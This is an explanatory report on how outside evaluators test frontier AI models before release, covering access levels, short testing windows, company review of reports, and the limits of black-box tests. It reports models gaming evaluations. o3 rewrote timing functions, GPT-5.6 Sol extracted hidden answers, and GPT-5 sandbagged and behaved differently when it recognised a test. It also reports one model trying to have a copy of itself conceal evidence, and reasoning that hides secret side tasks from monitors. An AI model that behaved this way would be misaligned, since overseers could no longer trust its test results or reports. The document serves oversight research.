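# The limits of voluntary cooperation in independent AI testing: access, timing and company goodwill

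## What independent testers need from an AI company

Independent testing of advanced AI means that people outside a company examine its models for dangers. The tests discussed here concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as developers, train and release these models. An independent evaluator can be a government institute, a non-profit or a firm. Evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it could act for long stretches outside human control, and how well the developer's safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. Anyone can investigate these questions once a model is on sale, but before release only the developer can grant access. Most of this pre-deployment testing has happened because a developer agreed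 to it, not because a law required it. Under this cooperation model, the developer largely decides what evaluators see, how long they have and what they may publish.

Four evaluators come up most often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US non-profit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer. It aims to judge whether the developers of these agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research, based in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them.

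The tests vary a good deal in cost and speed. In UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the cheapest kind is a set of questions, with a second model marking the answers against those of experts. Agent tasks come next. The evaluator gives the model tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden inside a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how people do on a task with AI and with existing tools such as internet search. All of these depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out a model's full abilities, so evaluators who find no danger cannot certify that none exists.

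### How an engagement runs

In most engagements, the two sides sign an agreement, the developer gives the evaluator access, the evaluator runs its tests and reports back privately, the developer reviews whatever the evaluator wants to publish, and then a public version comes out. METR (2026) described its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in unusual detail.

A standard non-disclosure agreement can affect much of an evaluator's daily work, as METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff learn not to confirm that they lack access to something, because ruling things out also reveals information. The policy also asks them to avoid blanket remarks such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this",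 except in official communications. AISI similarly uses one set of code names for companies and another for testing exercises. As a result, the outsiders who know most about a developer are among the least free to talk about it.

OpenAI then gave METR access to the model through its programming interface (API), so the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. METR got the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently one with safeguards removed) and a version that exposed the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

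The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no estimate that METR considered robust. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same software, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI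 had shared. Evaluators who run their own tests can therefore still need the company's data to interpret the results.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and it said it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. But METR also said OpenAI could lawfully have stopped it from publishing any judgement about risk that rested on confidential material, so it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

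The material cut at this stage is usually supporting detail. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what was omitted from another report after OpenAI's review: some specifics of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent the company. He too said that the conclusions and tone had not changed. Outside testers still have to argue for what they want to publish. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator who had just finished a months-long review of AI companies complained of having to justify in advance "every scrap of information" meant for the public. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with several developers, that its need for strong working relationships had given it "a relatively high bar" for deciding which redactions to contest.

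Money is the other obvious pressure on independent testers. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is funded by donations, including some from AISI, and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept extensive free use of the companies' models, which its staff use for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed this free use among the reasons why the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Even without paying METR, a developer that fell out with it could withdraw both a tool that METR's staff use every day and access to the developer's next unreleased model.

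METR's record gives a rough idea of how much independent testing depends on developers' consent. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download.

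### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can grant into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs. This still exceeds an ordinary customer's access if it includes a helpful-only model (a version that does not refuse requests), the chain of thought, and the option of turning off the filters that screen questions and answers. Grey-box access adds limited use of the model's internals. Evaluators may see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or may fine-tune the model (train it further on data they choose). White-box access covers all the internals, including the activations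 (the model's internal state as it works) and the gradients used to train it.

Evaluators need information about the training data, the developer's deployment plans, internal test results, and safety measures. A small disclosure can prevent a wrong conclusion. For example, if a model fails to answer a dangerous question, an evaluator who can read the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has been instructed not to answer. Some disclosures reveal very little. In one case, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

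The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, though evaluators have often had much less. In AISI's testing plan, the light, automated tier takes one to two weeks from start to finished report. The standard tier, with hand-built attempts to draw out the model's abilities, takes one to two weeks for the tests alone. Only the top tier includes full expert red teaming, sometimes with uplift studies, and it can take several weeks. A developer that grants one week therefore in effect limits evaluators to the light tier.

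Charnock and colleagues combined the three grants into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, earlier training snapshots, chain of thought and filters that switch off | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, brief statements about internal tests, list of safeguards and how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
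| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Adds detailed descriptions of internal test methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to the filters | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days | Models whose release turns on the results |

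At the first level, evaluators can give basic assurance and will probably find only obvious weaknesses. The second lets them stress-test safeguards properly and measure abilities with less statistical noise. The third offers the best chance of catching behaviour that a model does not show in its outputs. One kind of grant can sometimes partly replace another. Log-probabilities, for example, give a usable estimate from fewer samples, so they partly make up for a short testing period. But if an evaluator can only read the model's answers, a full description of the training data will do little to help it find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger.

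Charnock and colleagues called AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and most of its elements have a precedent at some developer. For AL3, however, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, though they used only public information and private arrangements may have gone further. Even AL1 is demanding by the standards of actual practice because of its 20-day requirement.

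Developers have real reasons to hesitate to give testers this access. Someone with log-probabilities can work out details of a model's size and architecture, and a malicious user could get help with hacking from a helpful-only model. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supporting evaluators also takes engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have mostly solved these problems with accounts that expire automatically, audit trails and a single liaison for visitors.

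AISI's wish list from 2024 includes items from the first two levels. It wanted the helpful-only model alongside the release version, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, fine-tuning, and regular technical talks with the people who knew the model best. It also wanted a guarantee that the developer would not log its tests, which none of the three grants covers. The British government had learned early that an evaluator working on a company's computers needs some assurance that the company is not watching its tests.

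### How the voluntary arrangement began

METR's first evaluations, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, date from March 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work with developers as "informal" pilots and says METR did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments, though it thought them important.

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each of them to agree to let a government task force test models before release. In June he announced that they would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the two sides had negotiated that wording but not what it meant. British officials asked for model weights. The companies refused to consider it because they regarded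 the weights as their most valuable property and feared that other governments would ask next. The officials cared more about keeping the companies friendly than about pressing the request, so they dropped it. They concluded that they could run their tests through a chat interface and privately conceded that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

The companies and the government's testers compromised on logging. The companies agreed not to keep records of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed to put no classified information into the models and to use stand-ins, such as asking about a harmless virus when they wanted to know about a dangerous one.

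In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where participants agreed that safety was a shared responsibility. He also turned his task force into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It would exchange information with companies through voluntary channels.

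At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Under the commitments, signatories should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", but they don't have to commission an external evaluation or act on one. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release, and the British and American institutes later tested models together. By January 2025, AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

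### What the companies have put in writing

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and these show how each company treats outside testing when it writes its own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%.

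One criterion is whether third parties will replicate the company's evaluations of what its models can do. Anthropic got 50% and OpenAI 25%, the two highest marks. OpenAI lost points because its framework provides for outside evaluation only where the company deems it necessary. The same condition applies to outside tests of its safeguards, which also depend on whether "high quality third-party testing is available". Leadership can therefore skip outside evaluation or testing for any given model without breaking a promise. Other frameworks have similar escape clauses. The Emirati company G42, for example, will seek external expert advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate".

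All twelve companies scored zero on another criterion because none committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. METR lacked this right in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

These scores grade written promises, and Stelling and colleagues caution that documents may not reflect what companies do. OpenAI's framework, for example, scored 25%, yet half a year later the company gave METR the railfree model, the raw reasoning and an account of incidents inside the company. The low score reflects how little OpenAI has promised in writing, so little would stop it from sharing less next time.

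### The case for cooperation

METR nonetheless defends the informal arrangement as more than a necessity. It called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and wanted to experiment with how third-party testing should work, without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. It ran its first evaluations before any government had an institute to do so. British legislation has moved far more slowly. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parliament had yet to see them in January 2025. A testing law written in 2023 would also have had to specify tests that hardly existed, and a year later AISI still thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify anything.

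Developers also tell a partner things that they might keep from an inspector. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which its model had tried to deceive people or get round restrictions, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. This somewhat reassured METR, which reasoned that a company able to catch and report such behaviour would probably notice worse behaviour. Companies can be this open more easily if they trust the evaluator with secrets, and METR considers it "very reasonable" for them to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. AISI wants to be a "constructive partner" whose findings developers use to repair safeguards before release. Developers might be less willing to take advice from a hostile evaluator.

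The case for voluntary cooperation is strongest when the company also wants the answer, and weakens as the questions turn to the company itself. If future models misbehave less, METR would like to know whether they have improved or only learned to escape OpenAI's monitoring, and it says nobody can settle this without deep access to internal systems. The voluntary arrangement doesn't entitle evaluators to that access. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". He said of the model weights, "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future."

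## Late and short access: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5

The AI companies promised the British government "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody specified how early. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of them had given no early access. According to a summary of the story in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Google DeepMind had shared its models with AISI before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

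In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee wrote that it was "concerned" by suggestions that UK AISI lacked access to unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. The committee said this would undermine the institute's mission "if true", and asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested. AISI gave a more positive account that year. It said it had tested one unnamed frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, since one pre-release test is roughly what you would expect from Politico's count of one cooperative company.

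### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google DeepMind, the only company that had kept its promise in Politico's account, became the main target of complaints a year later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it reports safety tests. It published a short card 22 days later, TIME reported, and added details of specific evaluations only on 28 April. Those details showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The card mentioned outside testers without naming any.

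In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini*, they objected to the delay, the thin account of external evaluations and Google's refusal to confirm whether AISI had taken part. They wanted Google to publish its safety reports on a set timetable and to name the government agencies and other outside testers for each model, with the exact dates of testing.

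Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that its models undergo rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it also said that it had shared the model with AISI, a government institute that existed partly to see models early, only after the public release on 25 March.

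Google's explanation for the missing report depended on what counts as a release. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, had called the launch "experimental". Google planned to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback, and publish a model card at the production launch. She said Google had already run safety tests. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. The parliamentarians therefore asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model.

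The choice of definition also affects how long a testing window looks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, put Google's longest "pre-deployment" window for Gemini 2.5 Pro at three to five weeks. Google gave testers the deepest access to a version called "Preview 05-06", a label that suggests 6 May, six weeks after the March launch. Presumably Google counted back from the finished model's release, so that several weeks of testing a product already in public use could count as testing before release.

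The parliamentarians' strongest argument was about disclosure, because the Seoul signatories had promised to explain whether and how government institutes took part in testing. Google gave that explanation to a journalist five months after the launch.

### Fifteen days with o3

OpenAI did let METR test its models before release, but only for a short time. METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini took 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published with the models in April 2025. METR's report described the time as "only three weeks", as quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

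METR tested checkpoints, snapshots of a model taken before its final version. OpenAI also gave it "a subset" of its internal test results and some help interpreting METR's results. METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3, higher than it had projected from earlier models. It also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts, and far more often on some tasks. One task was to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run.

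METR attached two cautions to these results. The first was that it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to a digest of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* (2025), so the measured time horizon is better read as a lower bound. The second concerned sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on a test. METR saw no sign of it in o3's outputs, but said it might not be visible there, and that reliable detection would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning.

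### Three weeks with GPT-5

Four months later, OpenAI gave METR some of what it had lacked, including the ability to read GPT-5's reasoning in some of the tests. By miclchen's account, METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and reported preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR's work took three weeks.

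OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about things METR could not observe. The company said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that these answers made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading, but it still had to take OpenAI's word for them. The Future of Life Institute found that the deepest access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 was to a helpful-only version through the programming interface, so nobody outside could check the answers by fine-tuning the model or looking at its internals.

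METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to sabotage AI development or mislead researchers about its abilities, or to copy itself and survive outside human control. It measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. METR used an automated monitor to search 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But when its staff read runs themselves, they found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

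METR took no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, and thought a sufficiently capable model could have deliberately undermined the tests. It judged this very unlikely for GPT-5, partly because of what OpenAI had told it. For models closer to dangerous levels, it wanted much more rigorous methods, perhaps including fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities.

OpenAI's control over publication was much the same as it would be for GPT-5.6 Sol a year later. Evaluators could publish freely about their tests of the released model, but they needed approval to publish anything from before release, to protect confidential information. OpenAI also had the final say over what the system card included about their work. METR worked under the same review in November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming.

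METR's most serious reservation was about timing. It said that if it had found a significant risk, the best time to act would already have passed when it first got access, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company or after someone steals its weights. GPT-5 illustrates the risk of harm inside the company, since outside testers finished testing only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly to its own staff.

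### How the windows compare

Three weeks was long by the standards of the time. The list below draws on a collection that miclchen researched with Claude and spot-checked. It includes only cases where someone published a duration.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
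| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days |

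In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues described access before release as ranging from none, to less than a week, to more than 20 business days, though they knew of no frontier company that appeared to have exceeded the 20 days in the European code. One possible exception is Elon Musk's company xAI, which told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested Grok-4 for more than five weeks. This is the longest window on record, but it is among the hardest to check because xAI did not name the testers.

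The few windows published for 2026 are no longer than those of 2025, and AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 is the shortest in the table. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't give the length. In July several testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. This is thin evidence for a trend, because evaluators run different tests and companies may not disclose their longer engagements, but it does count against the idea that windows have lengthened as models became more capable. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short windows and limited access on the voluntary arrangement, saying of the companies that testers "have to stay on their good side".

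### What the missing days cost

Time limits what testers can conclude because it limits how many runs they can do. Suppose a model does something dangerous, such as trying to switch off its monitoring, in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance of never seeing this in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So if testers never see the behavior in 300 runs, they can say with 95% confidence that it happens in less than about 1% of runs. If they never see it in 3,000 runs, the bound falls to about 0.1%.

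If each run takes eight hours, which is plausible for an agent on a long task, and the testers can keep 50 going at once, day and night, the 300 runs take two days and the 3,000 take 20. In a seven-day window the testers could finish at most 1,050 runs, enough for an upper bound just under 0.3% if none fails. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the testers then need more runs to bring it back to 1%.

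A model that fails once in 10,000 runs would still complete 3,000 test runs without a failure about three times in four, and would then fail about 100 times in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that test runs resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model that changes its behaviour when it notices a test, as GPT-5 sometimes did.

The 20 days include only machine time. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds suited to the model or repeat runs that broke. Evaluators also can't always do 50 runs at once. Axios found that testers often share a single connection with capped use. If five teams split 50 slots equally, each would need ten days for its 300 runs and 100 days for 3,000.

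Testers also have to start again if the developer changes the model partway through. Suppose a new version arrives after ten of the 20 days. The testers have 1,500 clean runs on the old version and time for 1,500 on the new one, so they can bound each version's failure rate at 0.2%. Combining the runs would give a bound of 0.1% only if both versions fail equally often, which the testers can't assume because the update may have changed the model's behaviour. If the new version arrives on day 18, they have time for 300 runs and a bound of 1% on the version the public will use. They could keep testing the old version instead, but their tightest bound would then apply to a version that won't be released.

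### Why developers keep windows short

One argument for short windows is that, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a model may change so much over 20 business days that evaluators end up with a version unlike the one the company releases. To have the final version tested for 20 days, a company would have to finish it and then hold it back. Long windows may therefore delay a release, and they tie up the staff who supervise the evaluators. A short test is easier to fit around a launch date and still gives outsiders some confidence that a model has not crossed a dangerous threshold.

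A company that accepts these burdens alone may lose ground to rivals that don't, but there are ways to reduce them. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5 as well as the final candidates, so they could build and debug their tests before the last version existed. Anthropic took summaries of outsiders' early findings and tried to reproduce them on different snapshots and on the final model. Both methods make better use of the days available, but in the second, the company itself does the checking that matters most for release.

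### Testing at intervals

Some evaluators think testing should not be organised around the release date. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before deployment suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars, which manufacturers crash-test before sale. An AI model can be dangerous while still inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in 2026 that a clever misaligned model would do harm "during training or internal evals already". On this view, even 20 full days of testing before release would come too late.

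One alternative is to assess a company's models periodically and allow for progress in between. METR did a little of this with GPT-5, judging that its conclusions would also hold for further development up to an improvement about as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. Three months later it could treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk increment on a model it already knew, after finding no changes in design or training incentives that seemed critical to risk. METR's periodic reviews of companies take the idea further.

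In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller schedule. Auditors would examine areas that change slowly, such as a company's governance, at regular intervals, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for what changes fastest. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should state its assumptions and expire when those no longer hold.

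Testing at intervals is risky because a model's safety margin may not last until the next test. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 15 minutes in August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was about 11 hours by METR's strictest count ten months later. METR may not have used the same tasks for both, and it did not trust the second number, but a margin that looked comfortable one summer could be gone by the next. Tests before release are also still needed because periodic tests can't check the safeguards on the actual product before millions of people start trying to get round them.

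A different testing schedule would not remove the developer's control over timing either. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says the timing of assessments should depend on factors including planned increases in a model's size and how easily a company could reverse a deployment. Only the developer knows when a larger training run is about to start, so an outside evaluator would still depend on the company to say when the next test was due.

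## What Apollo Research could not settle from outside the model

A longer testing period lets evaluators run more tests, but it doesn't settle how to interpret the results. Suppose an evaluator asks an unreleased model to break into a practice computer network and the model fails. The model may lack the skill, or it may have refused, needed better tools, failed on purpose, or changed its behaviour because it recognised a test. An evaluator with only black-box access often can't tell which.

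Black-box tests can prove that a danger exists, because a model that breaks into the network plainly can do it, but they are poor at ruling one out. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. For example, the 3/*n* bound on failure rates gives no protection against a backdoor that only a particular phrase sets off. If the phrase is three words long, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion candidates, and a tester trying 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to get through them.

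### Refusals and weak elicitation

Refusals are the easiest problem to fix. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, so a low score on a biology test may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Evaluators can tell the difference by testing a helpful-only version of the model, which is not trained to refuse.

Anthropic found an example while testing Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company compared successive training snapshots on about 200 dangerous-capability tasks and found eight on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. Five of the eight concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On three of those five, the later snapshots scored low because they often refused, while the helpful-only version answered and scored highly. An outsider with only the ordinary version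 would have seen a model that seemed to be getting less dangerous.

Weak elicitation is harder to rule out, because an evaluator never knows whether a better prompt or tool would have worked. Fine-tuning helps because a few examples can't teach a model much, so if its score jumps after a little extra training on them, the ability was probably there already. If a model starts to give a forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 samples to be 95% sure of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can read the chance of the answer's opening word from a single query. The developer's code would spare an outside evaluator from repeating the search for the right fine-tuning settings, which Casper and colleagues noted can take weeks or months.

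Full access to a model doesn't guarantee that tests will bring out what it can do. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice before release and still succeed afterwards. It judged the model "clearly under-elicited" on this test, so it had little confidence in the result. It had no other test ready.

### Models that hold back

A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. GPT-5 did this in some of Apollo Research's 2025 tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, according to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

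Evaluators who can read a model's raw chain of thought may find a plan to sandbag written there, and those with snapshots from training can look for scores that fall during training. Anthropic did both with Opus 4.6. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade 1,000 test transcripts for signs of sandbagging, and a researcher checked the ones it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging. Most of the eight falling scores had harmless explanations, such as the refusals, but Anthropic did not clearly understand two of them and suspected ordinary variation. It conceded that subtle sandbagging could "easily go undetected" if the model never wrote about it.

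The chain of thought is also becoming less revealing. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model had to carry out a harmful side task in secret while a weaker model watched for anything suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic checked separately whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning. It trained the base model on samples of that reasoning, either in the original words or paraphrased, and both versions did about equally well at maths. This suggests that the performance came from the readable content, at least in maths. An outsider could not repeat this check without being able to train the base model.

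Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder still because it can affect any result. Testers can learn something about it from outside by changing what they tell the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a quick and admittedly tentative experiment on two Anthropic models, using a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. But the experiment can't show what Fable 5.2 assumed in the runs without the extra line, so nobody can say whether 34% is close to the rate in real work.

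Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer, either. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their results in roughly matching cases from real use of OpenAI's Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, but 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. So an outside evaluator who knows that a model has noticed the test still doesn't know whether to adjust its score up or down. The comparison also relied on OpenAI's usage logs, which outsiders don't normally have.

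### Apollo's attempt to test Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo had already raised this problem in 2025, when it found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but, as Charnock and colleagues recount, worried that the model might have recognised the tests. With Opus 4.6 it went further and declined to give a verdict.

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second one the following Monday. Anthropic did not publish when access ended, but the system card was out by 6 February, so Apollo had less than two weeks. In preliminary testing Apollo found no "egregious misalignment", but it saw "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness", meaning the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) "without substantial further experiments",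 which it expected to take a significant amount of time, so it provided no formal assessment. It wrote that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

Apollo co-wrote this summary, and Anthropic published it with an admission that the engagement "did not yield conclusive results". Both deserve some credit, because listing the outside testers without their findings would have looked more reassuring. Apollo said it needed more experiments and more time, and the summary doesn't cite the depth of access as a problem, so the episode is partly another case of a short window. But more black-box runs of the same kind would not have helped, because the model would presumably have kept recognising the tests.

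UK AISI tested an early snapshot of the same model for three working days and did publish findings. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. In these tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Apollo ran different tests, which may be why it saw many more such remarks.

When AISI asked the models directly, Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It was also the least likely to mention them unprompted, so AISI's 2.3% figure does not show that it noticed tests less often. Shown one of AISI's simulated conversations and one from real use, Opus 4.6 picked out the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. Shown a single test conversation, Opus 4.6 recognised it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% for Sonnet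 4.5 and 12.5% for Opus 4.5. AISI acknowledged that the model might behave differently when a real opportunity for sabotage arose, or might sabotage research only very rarely or when confident it would not be caught.

### Looking inside the model

Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it might be. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers avoided asking by training linear probes on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers record the activations in situations they know to be tests and in others they know to be real use, then fit the probe to tell the two apart.

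Anthropic went further with Opus 4.6 and tried to reduce the model's awareness of being tested. It gave the model pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that roughly represents "this is a test". During its automated behaviour tests, Anthropic then suppressed that direction, a technique known as steering. As a control, it steered with directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

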